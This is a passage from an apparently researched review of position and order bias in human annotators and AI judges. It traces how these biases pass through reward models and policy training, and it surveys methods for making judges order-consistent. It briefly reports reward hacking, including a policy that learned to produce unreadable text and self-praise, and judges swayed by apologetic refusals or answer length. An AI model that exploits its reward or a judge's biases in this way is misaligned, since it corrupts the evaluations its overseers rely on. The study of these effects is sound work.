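Annotators labeled fewer tweets as hate speech when they judged offensive language first. The share fell by 1.4 percentage points when each tweet had two screens, one per question, and by 1.7 points when annotators went through the whole batch once for each question. These gaps are small, but Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same change lowered the share from 46.6% to 39.3%. One possible reason is subtraction, as with the survey questions about abortion. Someone who has just called a tweet offensive may think the next question is about something worse. The results for offensive language are less consistent, since its share fell by 4.6 points when it was judged in the second pass but hardly changed when it was judged on the second screen.

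The two-pass versions also raise doubts about fatigue, which Beck and colleagues thought was the more likely cause of the decline over a session. From the first tweet to the last, annotators' use of the second-pass label fell by about 6 points when that label was hate speech, but by less than 1 point when it was offensive language. If fatigue were the main cause, use of both labels should have fallen noticeably.

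The form also affected the models trained on these labels. The model trained on hate speech labels given on the second screen was 2.3 points less accurate than the one trained on labels given on the first. The models also disagreed about whether some tweets were hate speech. Agreement between their predictions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

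The labels themselves agreed even less. When each tweet was assigned the most common of its three labels, alpha between versions was only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech, so training seems to have smoothed out some of the differences. Kern and colleagues ran each version with only one group of annotators, so the experiment doesn't show how far two models would differ if their labels came from different people using the same form. Part of the disagreement between models may reflect who did the labelling.

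### When there may be no preference to measure

Correcting for order assumes that the annotator has an underlying preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that this is often false. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and from errors caused by the task, such as misreading it.

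They propose four checks, on the principle that a real preference should survive changes that don't matter:

- Time: does the annotator rate the same item similarly on another occasion?
- Wording: does the rating stay similar when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- Order: does the choice stay the same when the answers swap places?
- Related items: do the annotator's ratings of items that raise the same issue fit together?

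Annotators can pass every check and still measure different things. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean comforting.

Their experiments cover time and wording, but not order. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of model responses, they found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their large gaps, so the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in the full dataset.

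In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient. The scale may explain part of the difference, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce better reward models.

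They report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that annotators are careless. Adding a "don't know" option may not help much. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered one to half the annotators, and fewer than 3% chose it.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores. But they worry that the same 75% can arise in other ways. An annotator who has no preference and always picks the last answer would also choose A 75% of the time if A came last in three out of four showings. If A and B came last equally often, that annotator would choose A 50% of the time.

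They also consider the objection that better statistical models could handle all this without any new categories. For order, the objection is largely right. If the dataset recorded the order and included enough verdicts from this annotator, a regression with an order term would show no preference between A and B and a strong lean toward the last answer. The regression would not help with someone whose rating of "Hello" changes for no apparent reason.

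### People and AI judges compared

The fairest comparisons give people and AI judges the same kind of task. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), Koo, Lee and colleagues showed both groups pairs of model answers to short questions, with each pair in both orders. Each of the 75 crowd workers judged 15 pairs this way in one session.

The published human figure, 20%, is the larger of two shares: the pairs where workers chose the answer shown first in both orders, and the pairs where they chose the answer shown second in both. The other share could be anything from 0% to 20%, so F for people was between 20% and 40%, and D was at most 20 points in either direction. Choosing at random would make each share about 25%, so random choices could account for much of the human result. The workers may also have remembered some of their first choices, which would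 lower F.

The table gives D for people and for some of the AI judges. A positive D means a lean toward the first answer. For PARIKSHA, the limit on D comes from F.

| Judge | Source of the verdicts | D, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, averaged by pair | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | −5.1, if the second answers were no better |
| Majority of three workers | Watts and colleagues | within about 10 of zero |
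| GPT-4 | Watts and colleagues | within about 10 of zero |
| Crowd workers | Koo and colleagues | within 20 of zero |
| GPT-4 | Koo and colleagues | +11 |
| InstructGPT | Koo and colleagues | −10 |
| ChatGPT | Koo and colleagues | +35 |
| Baize 7B | Koo and colleagues | −95 |

Koo and colleagues conclude that people are less biased than AI judges on average. That holds for the models they tested from 2023 and early 2024, several of which nearly always chose the same position, but not clearly for GPT-4. The larger of its shares for the two positions was 17%, slightly below the 20% for people. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests of newer judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash leaned toward the second answer about as much as Nvidia's annotators did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned that way about four times as much.

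Comparing order effects in people and AI judges can easily mislead when the tests differ. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia call their annotators' 5.1-point lean small next to the 25% to 75% that Zheng and colleagues reported for AI judges in 2023. But Zheng and colleagues used a deliberately hard test, whereas many of Nvidia's pairs had a clear winner. The kind of question also matters, since Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's position bias was stronger on open questions such as writing tasks.

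*PerSo* (2026) had 15 models choose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve of them picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, a D of −10 to +16 points, and the other three favored the second by 20 to 31 points. The study also reports how often people picked each position, but those rates can't be converted into a D because the correct answer came second in most of the items people saw, so their choices partly reflect accuracy.

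The tasks also differ in other ways. Holbrook and colleagues found a 2.2-point recency effect in opinions about public affairs that people gave over the telephone, whereas the average lean of about 26 points toward the first position in Mazur's benchmark comes from models reading nearly identical stories. People who read two answers on a screen can reread the first after finishing the second. They also seem more willing than models to declare a tie. When the human annotators in PARIKSHA thought both answers contained made-up information, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

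When many people label D, their opposite leans can also cancel out, whereas a single AI judge that labels the whole dataset tends to repeat the same lean on similar pairs. Even if the average lean is the same, a reward model could learn the AI judge's bias more easily, especially if one model's answers usually come in the same position.

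## How order effects enter training and how judges are trained against them

A judge's order effects can reach a new model through the preference labels that train a scalar reward model, or through a generative reward model that compares answers while the new model is learning. Several teams have trained judges to depend less on order, and in the clearest tests flip rates fell by a fifth to two-fifths. Researchers know much less about whether the models that learn from these judges are better.

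### The margin that biased labels teach

Suppose an AI judge labels pairs of answers from two models, A and B, and a scalar reward model learns from the labels. A's answers are better by a log-odds of 0.4 and the judge has an order term of 1, as in the earlier averaging example. With enough labels, the reward model learns a margin equal to the log-odds of A's win rate.

| Order of the labelled pairs | A's win rate in the labels | Margin learned |
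|---|---|---|
| Any order, judge without an order effect | 60% | 0.4 |
| Random | 58% | 0.32 |
| A always first | 80% | 1.4 |
| A always second | 35% | −0.6 |

A fixed order can more than triple A's lead or turn it into a deficit, while random order keeps A ahead but shrinks its lead to about four-fifths of the true size. If the two models were equally good, a reward model trained on fixed-order comparisons would learn a false margin of 1 in favour of whichever model came first, through features that distinguish the two models' answers. With random order, it would learn no margin.

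The next stage of training can magnify an error in the margin. Developers usually train the new model, called the policy, to maximise its reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the odds of writing one answer rather than another are the starting odds multiplied by e^(margin/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, the true margin of 0.4 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by about 7, and the margin from randomly ordered labels multiplies them by about 5. The margin from labels collected with A always first multiplies them by about 1,100, while the margin from labels with A always second cuts them to a twentieth.

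If the shrinkage were the same on every task, a developer could offset it by lowering β, since only the ratio matters. But the shrinkage grows with the order term, which can differ between tasks, so the policy would learn least on the tasks where order influences the judge most.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar calculation for labels that shift with the rater's state. A shift in the preference probability from 50% to 53% changes the fitted margin by 0.12. That is small for one pair, but if it recurs across a class of prompts, it can give one kind of answer a steady advantage. The 5-point lean in Nvidia's human labels would produce a fitted margin of about 0.10 if one model's answers always came second.

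Reward models can also amplify patterns in their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that certain superficial features of answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. A scalar reward model can't amplify position directly, but it could amplify a feature that happened to correlate with one position in the labels.

A scalar reward model is exposed to order only when the text it scores contains a list of options. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models given such lists, and warned that training could pass the bias on to the policy.

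### Labelling by score

AI labellers can avoid order effects by scoring each answer alone. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared such scores with pairwise preferences from ten language models. They measured how often each method agreed with human preferences on Reddit summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, averaging each model's pairwise results over both orders. The scores agreed more often than the pairwise preferences in all 28 comparisons with usable results.

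GPT-4's scores agreed with people 76.1% of the time on the summaries, compared with 72.9% for its pairwise preferences. On helpfulness the two methods were almost equal (73.8% and 73.7%), but on harmlessness agreement was much higher for the scores (79.1% and 55.6%). Mistral's 8x7B model reached 51.2% on harmlessness with pairwise preferences, close to the 50% it would get by always choosing the same position. These averages don't separate position bias from poor judgment, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to order. Training on either kind of label would still pass on the labeller's errors.

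### When a judge supplies the reward

With a generative reward model, the judge may compare answers that the policy writes during training, instead of relying on a fixed set of labels. Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and each answer receives a reward. To calculate an answer's advantage, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

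Subtracting the group's average reward removes part of a position bias. If every answer in the group comes first in a comparison with the same reference answer, a bias toward the first position raises all their rewards, and the average rises too. But the bias also shrinks the difference in reward between good and bad answers. Suppose one answer is better than the reference by 0.4 and another is worse by 0.4. A judge without an order effect would prefer them to the reference 60% and 40% of the time, a gap of 20 points. A judge with an order term of 3 would prefer them 97% and 93% of the time, a gap of 4 points. Choosing the order at random for each answer creates a different problem, because some answers then get a higher reward just for being in the better position.

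RRM-7B is an extreme example of a judge with this weakness. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer followed the instructions, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 29.6% when the answers swapped places. With the answers in random order, RRM-7B scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Its results on IFBench, a similar benchmark, were almost the same (74.2%, 30.2% and 53.2%). A policy trained on these verdicts would get rewards that depended mostly on where its answers appeared.

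*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* introduces Rubric-ARM, a judge made of two models. One writes a list of criteria for the prompt, and the other uses the list to compare two answers. Training alternates between the two models and rewards each when the verdict matches the preference label. The answers appear in random order throughout training. In the paper's tests on six benchmarks, Rubric-ARM's accuracy differed between the two orders by an average of 1.3 points. The difference was 22.1 points for RRM-7B, and 4.6 and 6.2 points for two versions of another judge, RM-R1.

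The paper gives random ordering much of the credit but doesn't include a version of Rubric-ARM trained without random ordering. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge with the same two-part design and no reinforcement learning, already had a difference of only 2.5 points. The measure also behaves like D rather than F, so it can miss flips when they favour each position about equally often.

When Rubric-ARM supplies rewards, it compares each new answer with a reference answer in both orders. The new answer gets 1 if it wins twice, 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order and 0 if it loses twice. The researchers also used Rubric-ARM with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model, and kept only the pairs whose verdict was the same in both orders.

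### A penalty for asymmetry

Averaging over both orders corrects a judge's output but doesn't change the judge. Developers can also train the judge to give the same verdict in both orders. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* with Pairwise-RL, a system developed at ByteDance. Their reward model reads a question and two answers and gives the probability that one is better by completing the text with "yes" or "no".

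Training on each human-labelled pair has three steps:

1. The program puts both orders of the pair in the same training batch.
2. It computes the usual loss for each order, which is high when the model gives the correct word a low probability.
3. It adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two probabilities that the same answer is better, multiplied by 0.1.

For example, suppose the better answer gets a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The usual losses are 0.11 and 0.92, an average of 0.51. The probabilities differ by 0.5, so the penalty is the square of that difference, 0.25, times the weight of 0.1, or 0.025. The penalty is therefore small, and most of the correction for this pair comes from the usual loss on the order the model got wrong. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance chose a small weight to preserve some difference between the positions.

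The policy's reward is the average of the two probabilities, which is 0.65 in this example. An answer identical to the reference gets 0.5, whatever the model's position bias.

On new pairs similar to the training data, the pairwise model was 68.3% accurate in one order and 68.4% in the other. On less familiar prompts it was 74.4% and 70.5% accurate, so some order effect remained. Averaging the two orders gave 69.5% accuracy on the similar pairs and 74.4% on the less familiar prompts, compared with 65.8% and 70.9% for a scalar reward model. The pairwise model wasn't compared with a version trained without the penalty, so the gains could instead come from the both-order batches, from reading the answers side by side or from the yes-or-no format.

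### A reward for being right twice

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence on what each remedy contributes. The researchers trained Llama models at Meta to reason before giving a verdict. They built 22,000 pairs of answers in which the better one was known in advance. For ordinary user requests, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. For maths problems, the worse answer was incorrect.

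The basic version of J1 gives the judge a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. A stricter version processes both orders of a pair in the same batch and gives the reward only if both verdicts are correct. The difference matters when a judge can't tell which of two answers is better. The table shows the average reward such a judge gets from each of three habits.

| Habit | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if both are correct |
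|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer answer, when length is unrelated to quality | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strict reward gives a judge no credit for habitually favoring one position, a habit the ordinary reward does not discourage. But under the strict reward, a judge that can't tell which answer is better scores highest by consistently following some feature of the text, even a useless one.

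J1's results fit this reasoning. The table below shows the 8B model's performance on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs in which one answer is objectively right. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy in each order.

| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
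| Both orders, ordinary reward | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, strict reward | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Adding the second order to the training data made almost no difference by itself. The strict reward cut the published flip rate from 36.8% to 28.7%, but a little over half of the pairs that became stable were wrong in both orders. Average accuracy in a single order fell from 58.8% to 58.3%.

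The trade-off was better on JudgeBench's 350 harder pairs. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, while the share judged correctly in neither rose by only a point. But the 8B judge's accuracy still depended on the order. It was 12 points more accurate in the original order with the ordinary reward, and more accurate in the reversed order by the same margin with the strict reward.

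In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) used a similar reward for a judge that compares images as well as text. Before they added it, the judge picked answer A about twice as often as answer B in each training batch, although each was correct half the time. Afterwards it picked them about equally often. Their method swaps the answers and the names "A" and "B" in the judge's written analysis, then has the judge redo only the final evaluation and scores, which takes less compute than generating the whole analysis again.

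### J1's pairwise and pointwise judges

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1 on the same pairs. It scores each answer from 0 to 10 in a separate call, and both calls are rewarded if the better answer gets the higher score. The order of the answers can't change this judge's verdict, but it can give both answers the same score. The table shows results on PPE Correctness for the 8B pairwise judge trained with the strict reward and the 70B pairwise judge trained with the ordinary one, alongside the pointwise judges.

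| Judge | Right (pairwise: in both orders) | Flips or ties | Accuracy, counting flips and ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude from the first column of figures that the pointwise judge does better. That column puts the pairwise judge at a disadvantage, because it has to be right in both orders while the pointwise judge makes only one comparison. The last column averages the pairwise judges' accuracy over the two orders and gives the pointwise judges half a point for each tie. By that measure, the two methods are nearly equal. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge was about 3 points ahead at 8B and about 2 points behind at 70B.

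The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging therefore depends on the use. Pointwise scoring needs one call per answer, and it avoids having to choose which answers to compare when there are several for the same prompt. Pairwise judging gives a sharper contrast between two answers, and in J1's tests it scored them further apart.

### Comparing the two orders during training

A judge trained on both orders of a pair can still learn them as unrelated examples. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) linked the two orders through the advantage calculation. They had noticed that judges change their verdicts when the order is swapped more often on reasoning tasks than on chat, and took this as a sign that the judges were guessing.

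In their version of GRPO, the judge writes 32 judgments of each pair, 16 in each order. Each judgment's advantage has two parts. The local part compares the judgment's reward with the rewards of the other judgments in the same order, and the global part compares it with the rewards of all 32.

Suppose the judge always picks the first answer. It is right in all 16 judgments where the better answer comes first and wrong in the other 16. Within each order the rewards are identical, so the local part is zero and ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from the pair. Across all 32 judgments, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The global part is therefore +1 for the correct judgments and −1 for the others, so training makes the judge less likely to pick the first answer when it is worse.

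Xu and colleagues at Salesforce started from a 7B judge and compared several methods on the same roughly 10,000 pairs. The table shows the results on ReasoningJudgeBench, their set of 1,483 pairs.

| Training | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| One order per pair, better answer first in half | 41.3% | 24.5% |
| Both orders as separate examples | 38.8% | 28.4% |
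| The same, with twice the training time | 42.0% | 22.1% |
| Global part only | 38.0% | 31.4% |
| Local and global parts (J4R) | 45.0% | 19.5% |

The global part had almost no effect alone, so linking the orders seems to work only when the judge is also learning to do better within each one. As with J1, some of the newly consistent verdicts were wrong. The flip rate fell by 11.9 points, while the share of cases judged right in both orders rose by 7.4 points and the share judged wrong in both rose by 4.6 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). That is a better ratio of right to wrong than J1's on PPE Correctness, although the models, data and tests were all different.

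The judge improved on reasoning but did worse on two of three other tests. Its score fell from 83.3 to 77.8 on helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0 to 67.7 on long answers to open questions, but rose from 64.2 to 66.9 on summaries. The training pairs came only from maths and logical reading problems, which may explain the losses better than the new algorithm does. A second judge, trained the same way from a general-purpose Qwen model, improved on all three tests.

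### Weighting by the current lean

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) adjusted training in response to changes in the judge's order bias. They were at Alibaba, building a reward model for creative writing in Chinese. They started with example judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and trained their own model on each pair both ways.

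Even after this filtering, the new model was biased, but toward the second answer instead. The reinforcement learning that followed showed it every pair in both orders, and the rate at which it picked the first answer gradually moved to about 50% without any special correction, though it still varied from batch to batch.

To steady it, Jia and colleagues multiplied the advantage of each correct verdict by a weight. If the judge picks the first answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, a correct verdict for the first answer gets a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and a correct verdict for the second gets 60/50 = 1.2. The judge learns more from correct verdicts for the position it currently picks less often. The swings became visibly smaller. However, a first-pick rate of 50% means only that D is near zero, and Jia and colleagues don't report a flip rate.

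### Self-training on agreement

In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges at Baidu without human labels. The judge evaluates each pair eight times, scoring −1 if it prefers one answer and +1 if it prefers the other. The program averages these verdicts, adds the average of the labels it gave the pair in earlier rounds, and uses the sign of the total as the new label. The judge earns a reward for each verdict that matches the label, a penalty for each that contradicts it, and a small bonus for written critiques that resemble the others.

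This method seems to have reduced position bias, although there is no obvious reason why it would, since it doesn't involve swapping the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, and its labels would confirm that bias. For a 4B Qwen model, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench, rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning with human labels.

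Liang and colleagues treat accuracy in both orders as a measure of consistency, but it also rises when a judge becomes more accurate. On RewardBench, accuracy in a single order rose by 1.7 points, from 78.6% to 80.3%, while accuracy in both orders rose by 4.5 points, from 69.7% to 74.2%. Unless accuracy in the other order improved far more, the judge must have changed its verdict between orders less often. This may be because a judge's verdicts on uncertain pairs vary between repeats as well as between orders, so training it to settle on one answer reduces both kinds of variation. Training the same judge with its pairs always in one order would show how much the method depends on balanced data.

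### Evidence from trained policies

Better judges should produce better policies, but nobody appears to have measured how much of the improvement comes from removing order effects. The J1, J4R and ConsistRM papers evaluate their judges on benchmarks. Four of the other studies trained policies, and in each the study's preferred method scored higher than the alternatives. The scores in the table are on different scales.

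| Study | Policies compared | Scores | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | RM-R1 as the reward, Rubric-ARM as the reward | 52.3, 55.4 | Accuracy of the judges |
| Pairwise-RL | Scalar reward, pairwise reward averaged over both orders | 50.9, 52.3 | Reference answer, training algorithm |
| Jia and colleagues | Scalar reward, pairwise reward | 2.83, 3.84 | Training algorithm |
| He and colleagues | Pairwise AI labels, AI scores | 78.5%, 98.3% | Training algorithm |

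Rubric-ARM was less sensitive to order than RM-R1, but its overall benchmark accuracy was also more than 10 points higher. That alone could explain why a Qwen model learned more from it. On ByteDance's internal tests, the 70B policy improved most on basic language tasks (from 45.2 to 48.2) and long texts (from 70.6 to 73.1), closely followed by reasoning. Its developers attribute the gain in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit flaws in its reward. The 70B policy got slightly worse on one public coding test, from 47.4 to 45.9.

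The results from He and colleagues show how much the choice of algorithm can matter. The table gives the share of summaries that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to a reference summary. With AI scores, their own algorithm reached 98.3%, but PPO, a standard algorithm, reached only 65.9%. DPO with pairwise labels reached 78.5%.

Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't reliably predict the quality of the final policy either. In Jia and colleagues' study, the scalar reward model was more accurate than the pairwise judge on creative writing (64.7% versus 57.5%), but the policy trained on its rewards began producing unreadable text and long passages praising its own work. In a second pair of policies, which started from a model already trained to write, people preferred the policy trained on pairwise rewards in 28 cases and the one trained on scalar rewards in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be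 due to chance.

The direct harm from position bias may be limited, because a policy can't choose where its answer appears in the judge's prompt, whereas it can learn to write longer answers if the judge favors length. If the order is random or balanced, position bias mostly weakens the reward signal and adds noise, which more training data can partly offset. The danger is greater when the order correlates with the source of the answer, as in the fixed-order labels above, or when the bias is so strong that the judge's verdicts contain almost no other information.

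In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could train the same policy several times with the same judge and the same number of calls, varying only whether the judge sees the answers in a fixed order, in a random order, or in both orders with the scores averaged. Comparing the resulting policies would require human raters or a judge with a very low flip rate, since a biased evaluator would shrink the measured differences between them.

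## What an order-consistent judge can still get wrong

A judge can give the same verdict on a pair of answers a hundred times, keep it when their order is reversed, and still be wrong. Balanced orders and the other survey designs deal only with the influence of order, so they can't show whether a consistent verdict is correct.

### Repeatable, consistent and correct

Qwen 3 8B shows that a judge can be highly repeatable but still biased by position and often wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, it had a test-retest score of 0.992, where 1 means a judge always agrees with itself on the same prompt. It also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, with a first-pick rate 0.192 away from one half. On JudgeBench, it chose the correct answer in only 64.5% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

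The researchers ran every judge at temperature 0, so high repeatability isn't surprising. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar combination (0.988 and 0.125), though it was a much better judge.

A small lean doesn't guarantee good judgment either. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B scored 14.5 points above guessing out of a possible 50, a kappa of 0.29.

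| Judge | Size of D, MT-Bench | Kappa with people, MT-Bench | Kappa with correct answers, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38 points | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 points | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 points | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 9 points | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 points | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 point | 0.49 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.4-mini had almost no lean but agreed with people less than any other judge in the study. DeepSeek V3.2 leaned about seven times as much and had the third-highest agreement. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning for both models, so both might do better in normal use.

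The paper ends with a checklist for anyone deploying a judge: report kappa, swap the answers, repeat each judgment at least three times and use at least two benchmarks. The checklist also sets a limit for highly repeatable judges, whose first-pick rate should be within 0.10 of one half. That limit is lenient because it allows a D of almost 20 points.

### Habits that survive a swap

Swapping two answers doesn't change their lengths, so a judge that always picks the longer one passes every swap test. As in the J1 example, this judge is right only half the time if length has nothing to do with quality. Comparing more answers wouldn't expose the problem either. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C, so the judge's verdicts always form a consistent ranking.

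In early experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the AI judge preferred longer arguments, so the researchers struggled to tell whether a new prompt had improved the debates or only made the arguments longer. The preference looks weaker in recent tests. Sana and colleagues found that the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons, and some of those longer answers were presumably better. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

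Other biases are much stronger. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 AI judges which of two answers was safer. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4o chose the apologetic version 83 percentage points more often than the original, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 97 points more often.

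These figures average both orders, so position can't explain them. When GPT-4o compared two identical copies, it favored neither position. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool this way, but a developer couldn't find that out with a swap test.

### Contradictions among several answers

Comparing more than two answers can expose some errors that don't show up in a single pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SAGE that uses this approach. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

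SAGE needs no answer key. It measures the share of pairs whose verdict changes after the swap, including changes between a win and a tie. It also measures the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to leave a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The last column of the table gives the number of changes that the flipped pairs alone require. Each flipped pair requires at least one because its two verdicts contradict each other.

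| Judge | Pairs that flip, easy | Pairs that flip, hard | Verdicts to change, hard | Needed for flips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

Chance explains only part of the flips. When Feng and colleagues repeated 800 judgments 20 times each, about 97% of the verdicts matched the most common one for that pair. Two repeats of the same judgment should therefore disagree at most about 6% of the time.

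The second measure mostly counts the flips again. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradictions between different pairs add only 0.33 changes per question. This count is conservative because the measure resolves each flipped pair in whichever direction best fits the ranking. The gap is larger for people, but different annotators judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement among them.

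*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The study used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, and averaged the judge's preferences over both orders. GPT-4 Turbo produced a cycle on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and GPT-3.5 did so on 21% to 23%. Choosing by coin toss for each of the three pairs would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was close to random by this measure.

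Cycles were more common on instructions where the order of the answers had changed a verdict. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced some where all three of its preferences stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Even a careful judge can produce such cycles if it compares answers on accuracy, clarity and detail, and picks whichever wins on two of the three.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
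| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Detail | C | A | B |

An order-consistent judge can prefer response A to B for its accuracy and detail, B to C for its accuracy and clarity, and C to A for its clarity and detail. These verdicts don't depend on presentation order, but no ranking of the three responses fits them all.

Asking the judge to reason before deciding reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles. Feng and colleagues had more success when they asked the judge to write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, which cut the share of inconsistent pairs by 16%.

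Xu and colleagues at University College London found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models when they averaged the results from both orders. However, the rankings still depended on which model was the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every opponent.

If the answers have a true ranking, every contradiction means at least one verdict is wrong, but a judge that never contradicts itself can still get any number of verdicts wrong, as the judge that always picks the longer answer shows. Across 13 models, SAGE's flip rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on questions with known answers. This makes flip rates useful for choosing among ordinary models, but the correlation may not hold for judges trained to be consistent, since some of J1's newly stable verdicts were wrong.

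### Where surveys and judges differ

A poll gets much of its accuracy from asking many people whose errors are partly independent. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a factual question correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if an AI judge is right on 60% of questions and always gives the same answer to the same question, the majority of 101 calls will be no more accurate than a single call.

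Asking several different models is closer to polling, but their errors also overlap. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested panels of 5 to 17 AI judges on five benchmarks, and the majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. On Chatbot Arena, where the standard is the preference of ordinary users, a panel of 17 was wrong on 34%. If the judges' errors were independent, the majority would be wrong that often only if each judge were right about 55% of the time. Some of the apparent errors probably reflect users with unusual preferences, but shared mistakes are likely part of the explanation.

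Pollsters also need only the average, whereas a system may act on each verdict from a safety grader. Suppose a system shows users whichever of two answers a judge rates safer, and order decides the verdict on 10% of pairs. Even with random order, the judge will pick the less safe answer on half of those pairs, so about 5% of users will see it.

Survey options don't change in response to the results, either, but a model trained by a judge that prefers apologies can learn to apologise.

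### Safety grading and debate

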